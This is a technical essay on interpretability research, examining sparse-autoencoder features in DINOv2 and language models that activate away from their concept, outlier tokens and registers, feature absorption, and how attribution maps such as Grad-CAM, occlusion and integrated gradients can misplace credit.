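The unit outputs 1 for an edge with no object nearby. The output rises to 1.87 with an object on the left ($m_L$ = 0.87) and falls to 0.13 with the object on the right. Without an edge, it is always 0 because neither $m$ can exceed 1. So the architecture does not force a transformer to use the "Elsewhere" form.

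A forward pass through a transformer has no loops, so context must reach a feature without feedback, as in feedforward accounts of border ownership. Supèr and colleagues cite evidence that the brain can do part of this work without feedback from several higher areas. Removing that feedback impaired monkeys' figure-ground perception, but they could still detect textured figures.

Attention also resembles horizontal connections, since it moves information between positions at the same stage of processing. The main objection to horizontal fibres was that they are too slow, but this doesn't apply to a transformer, because attention can move information from the far corner of the image in one step, just as it can from a neighbouring patch.

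In a transformer, the closest match to feedback from grouping cells is information passed through the class token or a register. Such a token can collect information from many patches in one layer, and all the patches can attend to it in the next. The patches receive something very different from a grouping cell's feedback, though. In the model that von der Heydt describes, a grouping cell encodes only an object's location, size and rough shape, and its feedback amplifies neurons that the image is already driving. The same cell could serve a red triangle or a green one, because the neurons that respond to the triangle's edges encode its colour.

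Attention can add "rabbit" to the vector of a lawn token that contained nothing about rabbits, which makes an "Elsewhere" concept possible. Purely amplifying feedback could not add this content.

The analogy has other limits. A border ownership neuron keeps the same preferred side across hundreds of stimuli, whereas an attention head computes new attention weights for every image. Cortical signals can also persist after the figure that caused them is gone, but DINOv2 carries nothing over from one image to the next.

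In V1, context and direct visual input partly arrive in different layers of tissue, and Zhu and colleagues used this separation to study signal flow. A transformer adds both to the same vector, so experimenters have to change the image or the attention weights to separate them.

### Outlier tokens and registers

Attention can also concentrate information about the whole image in a few tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. Most of these tokens belonged to plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

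Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. Classifiers given outlier tokens were worse at predicting the token's position (22.8% correct, against 41.7% for ordinary tokens) and its pixels, but better at identifying the image as a whole. That advantage was small on ImageNet (69.0% against 65.8%) and much larger for identifying car models (85.2% against 10.8%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store global information. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared.

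*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and showed how to move the large values to an extra token without retraining. An outlier's location seems nearly arbitrary. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image by one patch, the final layer's attention to outlier tokens in CLIP-B/16 moved an average of 5.4 patch widths, compared with 2.5 for other tokens. Outliers could therefore produce the scattered maps that Han and colleagues saw in CLIP.

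### The class token as a relay

The information could reach the background in two steps, first from the object to the class token and then from the class token to the other patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) provides evidence for the second step in DINOv2-L. The paper tracks background patches that end up receiving more attention from the class token than any object patch does. These patches first attended strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, with a peak weight of 0.40. Their vectors grew sharply only from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

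Ma and colleagues then capped the weight any patch could give the class token and shared the excess among the other tokens. The tighter the cap, the shorter the affected vectors became, from an average length of 523 with no cap to 124 when patches could not read the class token at all. The vectors of ordinary background patches shrank by only 8%. This is strong evidence that reading the class token helps create outliers. The attention the affected patches received also fell, by 60%, but some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because Ma and colleagues had selected them for their extreme attention.

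They also show how small contributions could accumulate. In a simplified transformer where the class token $h_C$ keeps its direction and doubles in length at each layer, a patch's difference from it follows

$$h_i' - h_C' = (h_i - h_C) + \sum_j a_{ij}(h_j - h_C)$$

where the sum runs over the patches. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, the weights in the sum add up to at most $1 - \varepsilon$. The largest difference, relative to the length of $h_C$, then shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$ per layer. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, ten layers would reduce it by 40%. Real transformers have learned transformations that this model omits. And since it pulls the rabbit's patches towards the class token as well, it explains how evidence spreads but not why there would be a hole.

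### Global information or background texture?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) more recently reached a different conclusion about what outliers contain. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they trained separate SAEs on outlier tokens and on registers, and they report that features from outliers mostly concern background structure and texture, while features from registers are more semantic.

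Varma and colleagues' labels for the outlier features depend on the assumption that a feature describes the image patches where it is active, which context-defined features violate. For each feature, they took the nine patch tokens with the highest activations and had a vision-language model describe the corresponding image patches. Outliers tend to lie on plain background, so those patches would show plain background whatever the tokens contained. As a cross-check, they projected the activations into CLIP's space and found agreement with the labels, but they describe that agreement only qualitatively.

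They may not have studied the same phenomenon as Darcet and colleagues either, because their results come from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, and Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in DINOv2-Large and larger models. Varma and colleagues defined outliers as the longest 2.37% of patch vectors, so any model would have some by definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses a similar cutoff of 2% to test other architectures. For large models, the evidence better supports the earlier conclusion that outliers hold global information, because the classifiers tested the tokens' contents directly.

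Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token. This reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for outliers. However, removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47.05%, so the effect depends little on which features they removed. They suggest that disturbing more than one register makes the model fail. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction may instead have caused most of the reduction, since its output had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original vectors. Passing the registers through the SAE without removing any features would show how much of the reduction comes from reconstruction alone.

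Registers seem to hold more than one kind of information. In DINOv2-B, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that were active only on registers, and one that was active only on the class token. The register-only features, which an ordinary heatmap omits, responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style, rather than to particular objects. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the semantic features that Varma and colleagues report. Fel and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all tokens, so a "rabbit" feature active on both registers and patches would not count as register-only.

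Neither outliers nor registers fully account for "Elsewhere" concepts. Outliers make up about six patches in 256, far fewer than an "Elsewhere" concept covers, and Fel and colleagues used a model whose registers should have removed the outliers. But registers don't stop information from spreading to ordinary background tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, adding registers eliminated the unusually long vectors, but the patch most similar to the class token was inside the object's box in only 41.5% of images, compared with 42.7% without registers.

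Registers might instead serve as a relay, as the class token does. One could find the route in DINOv2-B by blocking the background patches' attention to the rabbit's patches, the class token and the registers, separately and in combination, and measuring the "Elsewhere" concept each time. The control would block a similar amount of attention to random background patches. If only blocking attention to the rabbit's patches turns the feature off, the information travels directly from those patches, as in the nine-patch example. If blocking attention to the class token or the registers is enough, the information passes through those tokens.

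## Do language models have features that are active away from their concept?

Many features in language models are active on one word because of another. But nobody seems to have demonstrated a complete text equivalent of the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2. Such a feature would be active on the words around a mention of rabbits but not on the word "rabbit", and deleting the mention would turn it off.

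### Displacement runs forward

Most current language models read text from left to right. When token *i* gathers information, the model sets the attention weight $a_{ij}$ to zero for every later token *j*. Otherwise the model, which learns by predicting the next token, could simply copy the answer. In the notation used earlier,

$$A_k(q, p) = 0 \quad \text{for every } q \text{ after } p$$

In "The rabbit sat on the grass", a feature at "grass" can depend on the rabbit. In "On the grass sat a rabbit", it can't. So while an image feature can surround its object, a text feature can only trail behind it. (Models such as BERT, which read in both directions, don't have this limit.)

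Sometimes the delay is unavoidable, because it takes several words to express the concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The two versions differ only in the first digit, and an 8 isn't alarming until later words show that it is part of a dose. At the digit, the reading for "terrified" barely differed between the two versions in early layers. The difference grew in later layers and peaked just before the model's reply.

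Dependence on distant text is also common. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the passages that activated each one most and traced the activity back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. The study examined neurons, not SAE features, but it is evidently normal in a language model for nearby tokens to account for a low share of the activity. A more informative test is whether a feature is active on words unrelated to its cause.

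### Full stops, colons and newlines

Punctuation is an obvious place to look for features that are active away from their concept. A full stop has little meaning of its own, and it comes after the sentence it ends, so its vector can hold information about the whole sentence.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which experimenters set the vectors of chosen tokens to zero while a model answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the last five of its twelve, performance stayed high when they zeroed almost everything except full stops and question marks, but collapsed when they zeroed only those two marks. However, the prompt often ends with a question mark, and a model predicts from the final token, so part of this result may simply reflect whether that token was zeroed.

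Newer models did not show the same pattern. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient only in the first and last layers. The first-layer result is hard to explain as stored information, because attention has barely begun to move information between tokens by then.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) also found that punctuation and small words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of context. Deleting them lowered scores on a multiple-choice exam and on a test of reasoning over long texts, even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the answer. But the deletions also make the text strange, which could lower the scores by itself.

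*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that information moves to a carrier token. In its experiment, Gemma-2-2B received prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and ended in a colon. After layer 17 of 26, interfering with the vector at the word had little effect on the answer. By then, attention had moved the information about the letter to the colon.

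A colon also comes just before each of Claude's replies in the tests by Sofroniew and colleagues. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions to get a direction that works like a probe. For eight messages, they compared the readings at the colon and at the punctuation ending the user's message with the average reading over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation was 0.87 for the colon and 0.59 for the punctuation.

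The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only eight messages. But the readings at the two tokens had a correlation of only 0.11, which suggests that the colon doesn't just repeat the user's emotion. An activation map would show "sad" or "loving" on a punctuation mark, even though the cause is in the user's message and the effect is on the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a text version of the identical-edge experiment. A user writes that things with their partner have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In early layers, the reading for "happy" differed mostly at the changed word. In late layers, it also differed across the shared description, most of all at "throwing", and again at the colon. Because the text at those points was the same, the difference must have come from the earlier text.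 This is clear evidence of displacement but not of inversion, because the emotional word also affects the reading.

In Gemma-3-4B, the token before a reply is a newline. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studied SAE features at this newline and other tokens between turns while the model replied as itself, told stories or played characters such as an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The study kept features that were often active, differed between these settings, did not depend on the exact wording of the instructions and had a consistent effect when amplified or suppressed. At the final newline, the number of such features rose from 18 in layer 9 to 83 in layer 17 and 90 in layer 22.

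Most of the increase came from features for tone and for subjects such as animals, teaching or heavy machinery. Features for quite specific content can therefore be active on a newline. But Danilov and colleagues looked only at the tokens between turns and at the pronouns "you" and "I", so an animal feature they counted at the newline might be just as active on the word "dog".

### Coffee features

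A feature for coffee may be the closest thing in text to an "Elsewhere" concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, whose features were labeled by another language model. They tested three coffee features on single words and short phrases.

| Label | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | "Coffee" and related words, in any context |
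| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | Weakly "coffee" itself; most strongly words near a mention of coffee |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words that follow "cup of" or "drank" |

The second feature is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", so its activity on "Africa" depends on the mention of coffee. The feature is weaker on "coffee" than on the words nearby. This resembles an "Elsewhere" concept, although the feature is still active on "coffee" itself.

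Coffee comes from Africa, so the feature may instead require both a coffee-related place and a mention of coffee, like the earlier feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby". Ronge and colleagues think it behaves roughly as its label suggests. One could check whether the place matters by testing a phrase like "coffee from upstairs". If the feature is also active on "upstairs", it signals that coffee is mentioned nearby, whatever the current word is.

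The third feature has the more misleading label. It doesn't respond to the word "coffee" alone, but it is active in "cup of poison". Its label probably reflects what people usually drink in the passages the labelling model received. Under the two edits introduced earlier, the feature stays active when the word at its position is replaced, but it depends on the words before that position. That makes it context-defined, unless "near" includes the previous two words.

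These are a few hand-picked features and very short phrases, so they don't show how common such features are or whether the activity lasts for a whole paragraph. The labels are not much help in finding more. Across the model's 32 layers, Ronge and colleagues counted over 150 features whose labels mention coffee. One of them, labelled "references to coffee", is active on the letters "coff" and therefore also on "coffin".

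### Broad labels with local triggers

The coffin feature, by contrast, has an activation map that points to the right place but a label that is too broad. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in features that supposedly represent reasoning.

Researchers usually find such features by comparing activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on ordinary text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference. They found the words that activated each feature most in the solutions, such as "wait" or "let", and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

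The higher figures are based on a lenient standard, since they include small effects and use the best result from several insertion methods for each feature. One method inserted the trigger words together with the words that usually precede them. Even so, a few words are clearly enough to activate many features that look like signs of reasoning.

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 features that the insertions did not explain. Gemini proposed what each feature detected, then searched for evidence that the feature did not detect reasoning. It wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature, and reworded the solutions to remove the suspected trigger without changing their content. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "We are given". The test was strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to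 find counterexamples. It would help to know how often a well-understood feature, such as one for French text, passes the same test.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such triggers. Suppose a vector contains a fixed cue of size 1, such as the word "wait", plus reasoning content of total size 1 that varies over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. In their simplified model, a penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a size of 0.8, while by their formula the reasoning content keeps at most about 5% of its energy (squared size). The SAE therefore captures the cue well but loses most of the reasoning content.

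A context-defined feature misleads in the opposite way, because its map leads to a label that is too local, so it needs a different test. Inserting a feature's top words into unrelated text shows when a supposed reasoning feature only detects "wait". But if the second coffee feature depends on nearby mentions of coffee, inserting "Africa" would not activate it. The test would then classify it as context-dependent, as it did 10% to 55% of the supposed reasoning features.

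### Features for the next word

Language models also have features that are best described by the word they make more likely. In "a cup of", a feature might be active on "of" because of "cup" and raise the score of "coffee". An activation map would highlight "of", a cause map would highlight "cup", and a list of the feature's effects would include "coffee". A next-word feature doesn't require distant context, so it can be either local or context-defined.

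Liu and Deng estimated how common such features are without running any text through the model. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores and checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

The overall figure of a quarter depends heavily on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds, so it should not be read as the share of all features that predict the next word. To be counted, a feature had to pass three thresholds, each set at the median of one reference layer. At that layer, no more than half of the features could pass, and only an eighth would pass if the three measures were unrelated.

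Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to read input words and to score output words, so a feature that recognises the current word "coffee" can look like one that predicts it, especially in early layers. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so the two roles can be distinguished. Its features that line up with input words are common in early layers and nearly disappear after the first third of the model. Those that line up with output words rise from almost none to over 50% in the last layer.

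### Gaps where the concept does appear

A feature can also be inactive on words that clearly show its concept, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the first-letter information. Deleting this second feature had a significant effect on the model's spelling, but no longer did once they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

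The sparsity penalty causes this because everything that is "short" also starts with "s". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with invented data in which a general property is present 25% of the time, and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. If each property has its own feature of strength 1, the average penalty is proportional to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Alternatively, one feature can represent the general property alone and another can represent both together. If the two directions are at right angles, the combined feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the average becomes

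$$0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

Both arrangements give perfect reconstruction, so training leads to the second, in which the general feature is inactive whenever the specific property is present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption could turn a displaced feature into an inverted one, though it doesn't displace features on its own. The "starts with S" feature is active on "snake" because of the word "snake", and its inactivity on "short" doesn't make it active elsewhere. But suppose a model stores "this text has mentioned a rabbit" at every token from the mention onwards. The word "rabbit" implies this information, just as "short" implies its first letter, so a specific feature for "rabbit" could absorb it. The general feature would then be active on all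 the later tokens except "rabbit". The SAE in the nine-patch example produced an "Elsewhere" concept in the same way.

Partial absorption might also explain why the second coffee feature is only weakly active on "coffee". To test this, one could check whether the features active on "coffee" contain part of that feature's direction.

### Credit for the first token

Every text that Llama processes begins with the same marker token. Nothing comes before it, so it can attend only to itself, and its vector in each layer is identical for every prompt. Ronge and colleagues found features that are far more active on this token than on any word. One, labelled "monetary values and financial information", reaches 156 there. The feature for mentions of coffee is about as active on the marker as on text about coffee. This activity is the same for every text, so it can't carry information about the text.

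The first token also affects attribution graphs, diagrams of how features and neurons contribute to an output. Arora and colleagues found that in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the credit for a neuron's activity goes to the first token. They suspect this is due to an attention sink, where attention heads put their weight on the first token when nothing else is relevant. They exclude this token from all their analyses of what activates a neuron.

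The exclusion is reasonable in one respect, since a vector that never changes can't explain why a neuron responds to one text and not another. But the amount of attention the first token receives varies with the rest of the text. Arora and colleagues' method treats attention weights as constants, so it gives no credit to the tokens that determined them.

This can hide a word's effect, as an invented example shows. A head scores "rabbit" at 5, the first token at 3 and each of eight other words at 0. After exponentiation, as in the nine-patch example, the first token receives a weight of 20.1/176.5 = 0.11. If "table", which scores 0, replaces "rabbit", the weight becomes 20.1/29.1 = 0.69. A neuron that depends only on what the head moves from the first token is therefore much more active when "rabbit" is absent, which is a case of encoded absence. In both sentences the method attributes the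 neuron's activity entirely to the first token, and excluding that token leaves no attribution at all. "Rabbit" never appears in the graph, although it lowers the neuron's activity by more than four fifths.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. It also affects the finding about the eight preceding tokens, because the reported shares leave out the first token and, in later layers, describe less than half of the total credit. One could estimate the missing part by replacing earlier words one at a time and comparing the real change in each neuron with the credit each word received. Arora and colleagues mention that their system could be extended to assign credit for the choice of where to attend.

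### Looking for an "Elsewhere" concept in text

A full analogue would (1) be active on many words after a mention of its concept, (2) become inactive if other words replaced the mention, (3) stay active if the later words changed, and (4) be inactive on the mention itself. The coffee feature that responds to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" clearly meets condition 2. The feature that responds to "cup of poison" meets conditions 2 and 3, but only for words right after its trigger. The emotion readings meet condition 2 and extend over many words.

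The fourth condition has to be tested carefully in a left-to-right model, because a feature that means "coffee came up earlier" will be inactive at the first mention of coffee, just as a real "Elsewhere" concept would be. The two differ at the second mention, where the "Elsewhere" concept would still be inactive but this feature will be active. The experiment therefore needs texts that mention the concept twice, with a neutral passage in between.

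| What the feature represents | First mention | Neutral passage | Second mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "coffee" | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Coffee as the topic so far | Active | Active | Active |
| Coffee came up earlier | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Coffee came up, but not at this word | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Only the last row is a full analogue. Each text would also need a version that replaces both mentions of coffee with an unrelated word of the same token length. If a feature stays active in the neutral passage of that version, it doesn't depend on coffee. Repeating the test with neutral passages on several subjects would show whether the feature depends on the words it is active on.

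With public SAEs, researchers could run this test for hundreds of concepts and check every feature automatically. Testing 32,000 features at a 5% significance threshold would produce about 1,600 false positives per concept, so researchers should choose candidates using half of the texts and confirm them on the other half.

Even if a feature passes, absorption could still explain the result. To test this, researchers could adapt the probe experiment proposed for the rabbit photographs by training the probe on the neutral passages and applying it to the second mention. The word "coffee" may affect the probe by itself, so the baseline would be the same word in texts where coffee had not come up before.

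## How do these features mislead attribution?

A context-defined feature can lead a researcher to the wrong part of an image even when every number in the analysis is correct. In the rabbit photograph, an "Elsewhere" concept may be one of the main contributors to the classifier's "rabbit" prediction, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude from the activation map that this contribution comes from the grass.

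### A correct score in the wrong place

DINOv2's classifier adds up contributions from tokens. Leaving out the class token, the score for class *c* is

$$y_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_p \sum_k z_k(p)\, W'_{kc}$$

where *n* is the number of patches. Suppose a feature for ears and fur adds 0.88 to the "rabbit" score from the 30 patches on the animal, and an "Elsewhere" concept adds another 0.88 from the 226 patches around it. The importance score ranks the two features equally, and this is right, because setting either one to zero would cost the classifier 0.88. If you sort the same total by token instead of by feature, half of it comes from background tokens. This is right too, as a statement about tokens.

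The background tokens hold half of the evidence, but attributing that half to the background of the photograph is wrong if the concept only signals a rabbit elsewhere. In that case, replacing the grass with sand leaves the score at 1.76, while painting out the rabbit reduces it to zero.

### Mistakes that follow from the map

The most direct error is to wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings. Fel and colleagues warn that heatmaps of "Elsewhere" concepts could lead to this mistake. In the example above, a researcher might report that the classifier is "50% reliant on background".

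Setting a feature to zero measures only how the feature affects the output. If doing this to a feature labelled "grass" halves the classifier's score, it looks like proof that the classifier needs grass, but the result would be the same whatever had made the feature active.

Taking the label "grass" from the most active patches is a second error. It is hard to notice because the label fits the familiar idea that classifiers learn shortcuts.

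A team that believes the finding may then try to repair a fault that the model doesn't have:

- **Retraining on new backgrounds.** The team pastes rabbits onto sand and snow and trains the classifier again. The concept never depended on grass, so it can stay active on the new backgrounds, and the heatmap looks as bad as before.
- **Masking the background.** The team blacks out everything except the rabbit before classifying the image. A pure "rabbit elsewhere" feature could remain active on the black patches. Any loss of accuracy might come from the strange-looking image, but the team would probably blame the missing grass.
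- **Penalising background activity.** The team trains the model to keep its evidence on the object. This could remove a valid signal about the rabbit while leaving a real shortcut in place elsewhere in the network.

Besides losing money and time, the team may stop looking for the model's actual shortcuts once the heatmap looks better.

### Real reliance on backgrounds

Someone who knows about "Elsewhere" concepts may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real shortcut as harmless context. This is especially easy to do with a feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby", because it disappears when the rabbit is removed, even though it also depends on the grass.

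Image classifiers use backgrounds to recognise objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs, filled in the holes, and tested 35 models on the objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on a plain or noisy background than for the original photographs. Given only the background, six representative models still picked the missing object's class from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time on average.

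Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto other objects' backgrounds. They ranked the pairs by how differently a group of trained classifiers represents the two classes, so a hen on another bird's background would be a close match. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairs. All 35 models showed this decline, but on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with signs of people, accuracy rose with distance.

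These figures may slightly overstate the effect of backgrounds, because a filled-in photograph can retain a shadow or another trace of the object. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found such traces in some images after erasing objects to test whether 30 vision-language models would still report them. Excluding those images lowered its average measure of reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228. Pasting an object also leaves edges and changes its size, but Bersch and colleagues still found a decline after controlling for both.

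Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controls more directly for the effect of pasting. Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. The classifiers chose among eight labels, such as car, dog and airplane. Li used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the hardest way of matching the eight objects with eight backgrounds, then tested that matching on the other half with new photographs. The 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check were right 50.3% of the time with random matches and 43.7% with the hardest one.

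Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for most of that drop. The effect of a background depends heavily on the object. In the classifiers that Li used to choose the match, putting airplanes in front of buildings instead of plain grey lowered accuracy by 51 points, while putting them in front of clouds lowered it by only 4. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. An average figure for "reliance on backgrounds" therefore doesn't show whether the grass matters for rabbits in a particular model.

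### Where each method puts the credit

Whether an attribution method repeats the activation map's mistake depends mainly on how far back it traces the information. If it assigns credit to tokens in a late layer, the credit goes to the positions where self-attention has moved the information. Tracing all the way to the pixels can lead back to the rabbit.

Grad-CAM stops at the tokens. It computes a weight $\alpha_k$ for each channel *k* of a chosen layer by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions, then produces the map

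$$L(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big)$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the activity of that channel at position *p*. The position enters this formula only through the activity there. Applied to the final tokens of a classifier that averages them, Grad-CAM simply reproduces the token-by-token sum from the rabbit example, with negative totals set to zero. It therefore inherits the displacement in full.

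In a standard vision transformer, the classifier reads only the class token, so Grad-CAM maps of the final patch tokens can be nearly blank. People choose an earlier layer instead, and the map depends on which layer they choose. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for a single ViT-B/16. In their examples, all made from one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlight the dog and others look almost inverted. A researcher could pick whichever map looks most convincing. Of the 175 papers Wall and colleagues audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

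*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also attributes Grad-CAM's poor results on transformers to the weak link between late tokens and their original patches. But Grad-CAM often does highlight the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 images. On ViT-B/16, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within a box around the object in 93% of images, the highest rate of any method on that network. A random point would do so about 61% of the time, because the boxes are large. This fits the earlier finding by Schaffer and colleagues that object patches outscore the background in almost every image for a standard ViT-B/16, which leaves little displacement for Grad-CAM to inherit.

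A stricter test measures how much of the map's total brightness lies within the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues ran it for six methods, and none put more than 60% there on any network. Some of the remaining brightness could reflect the classifier's real use of the background, so it is not necessarily all error. A high score also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a method that always highlighted the object would score well even on a classifier that ignored the object.

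Occlusion and RISE change the image and measure the effect on a class score or a feature's value. Covering the lawn has no effect on a pure "rabbit elsewhere" signal, but covering the rabbit removes it, so the signal is attributed to the rabbit, as it was in Fel and colleagues' masking test. Both methods treat the network as a black box, so their results don't depend on which tokens carried the signal.

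Integrated gradients also assigns credit to pixels. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, fades in the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between $f$'s values for the real image and the baseline. The gradient passes back through self-attention, so the credit can reach the rabbit. But with a black baseline, a pure black pixel gets no credit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. A black rabbit on a bright lawn could therefore be almost absent from the cause map.

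Han and colleagues traced CLIP features mainly with AttnLRP, which propagates credit backward through each attention head. The head's output is a sum of products $a_{ij}v_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $v_j$ is the content it moves. AttnLRP assigns half of the credit to the content and half to the weights. Each weight depends on a comparison between a query vector from one token and a key vector from the token it attends to, and AttnLRP splits the weight's credit equally between the query and the key.

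This rule can leave some credit in the wrong place. When a lawn token reads information from the rabbit, the lawn token supplies the query, which gets about a quarter of the head's credit if we ignore the softmax step's effect on the total. Some of that credit may end up on the lawn, even if a token showing sand would have read the same information. A small amount of credit on the grass in an AttnLRP map is therefore weak evidence that the grass matters.

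The expected results for an idealised "Elsewhere" concept are:

| Method | Assigns credit to | Brightest area | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | Tokens where the feature is active | Background | Does not measure causes |
| Grad-CAM on a late layer | Tokens in that layer | Background | Changes with the layer and weighting |
| Occlusion and RISE | Areas of the image | Rabbit | Uses images unlike the training data |
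| Integrated gradients | Pixels | Rabbit | Changes with the baseline |
| AttnLRP | Patches of the image | Rabbit | Changes with the rules for dividing credit |

Activation maps correctly show where a feature is active, and arguably nobody intended them to show what causes the activation. The problem is the usual practice of labelling features from their most active patches. A label such as "grass" is a claim about what makes the feature active, even if the person who wrote it didn't think of it that way.

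### What is wrong with cause maps

A better objection is that cause maps have their own faults. Covering part of an image produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and researchers can mistake the model's response to this unfamiliar picture for the effect of removing that content. This distortion is called missingness bias.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map of this scan would assign importance to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. The errors were systematic, since masking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy".

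Missingness bias is an unlikely explanation for the results on "Elsewhere" concepts. RISE hides every area about equally often, so if black squares lowered the feature's value equally wherever they fell, the map would be roughly even. The rabbit appears bright only if covering it lowers the feature's value more than covering the lawn does. A subtler bias could still contribute, for example if black squares are more disruptive over detailed areas than over plain ones.

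Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and train one linear transformation of its class scores, so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the full image. In their tests, this was competitive with retraining the whole model. Because the method corrects class scores, a researcher who wants a cause map for a single feature would need to develop and test a similar correction for that feature's value.

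Another remedy, which works only for transformers, is to delete a patch's token instead of blacking out the patch, so that the model receives a shorter list of tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that this avoids missingness bias, and gives examples of masked images that transformers still classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not.

Deleting tokens creates a new problem for context-defined features. A blacked-out patch of lawn still has a token that can carry the signal about the rabbit, but deleting the token removes that signal along with the grass. If the classifier reads the "Elsewhere" concept from the background tokens, deleting them all would remove the concept's contribution, and the researcher would again conclude that the classifier needs the background. Token deletion therefore partly measures where the evidence is stored,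 which cause maps are supposed to avoid.

A realistic fill may be the better compromise. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* measured the effect of editing alone by filling in object-sized patches of background that contained no labelled object. In the two models tested, this changed the log-odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object the question was about. Editing alone could therefore explain only a small part of the effect of erasing the object.

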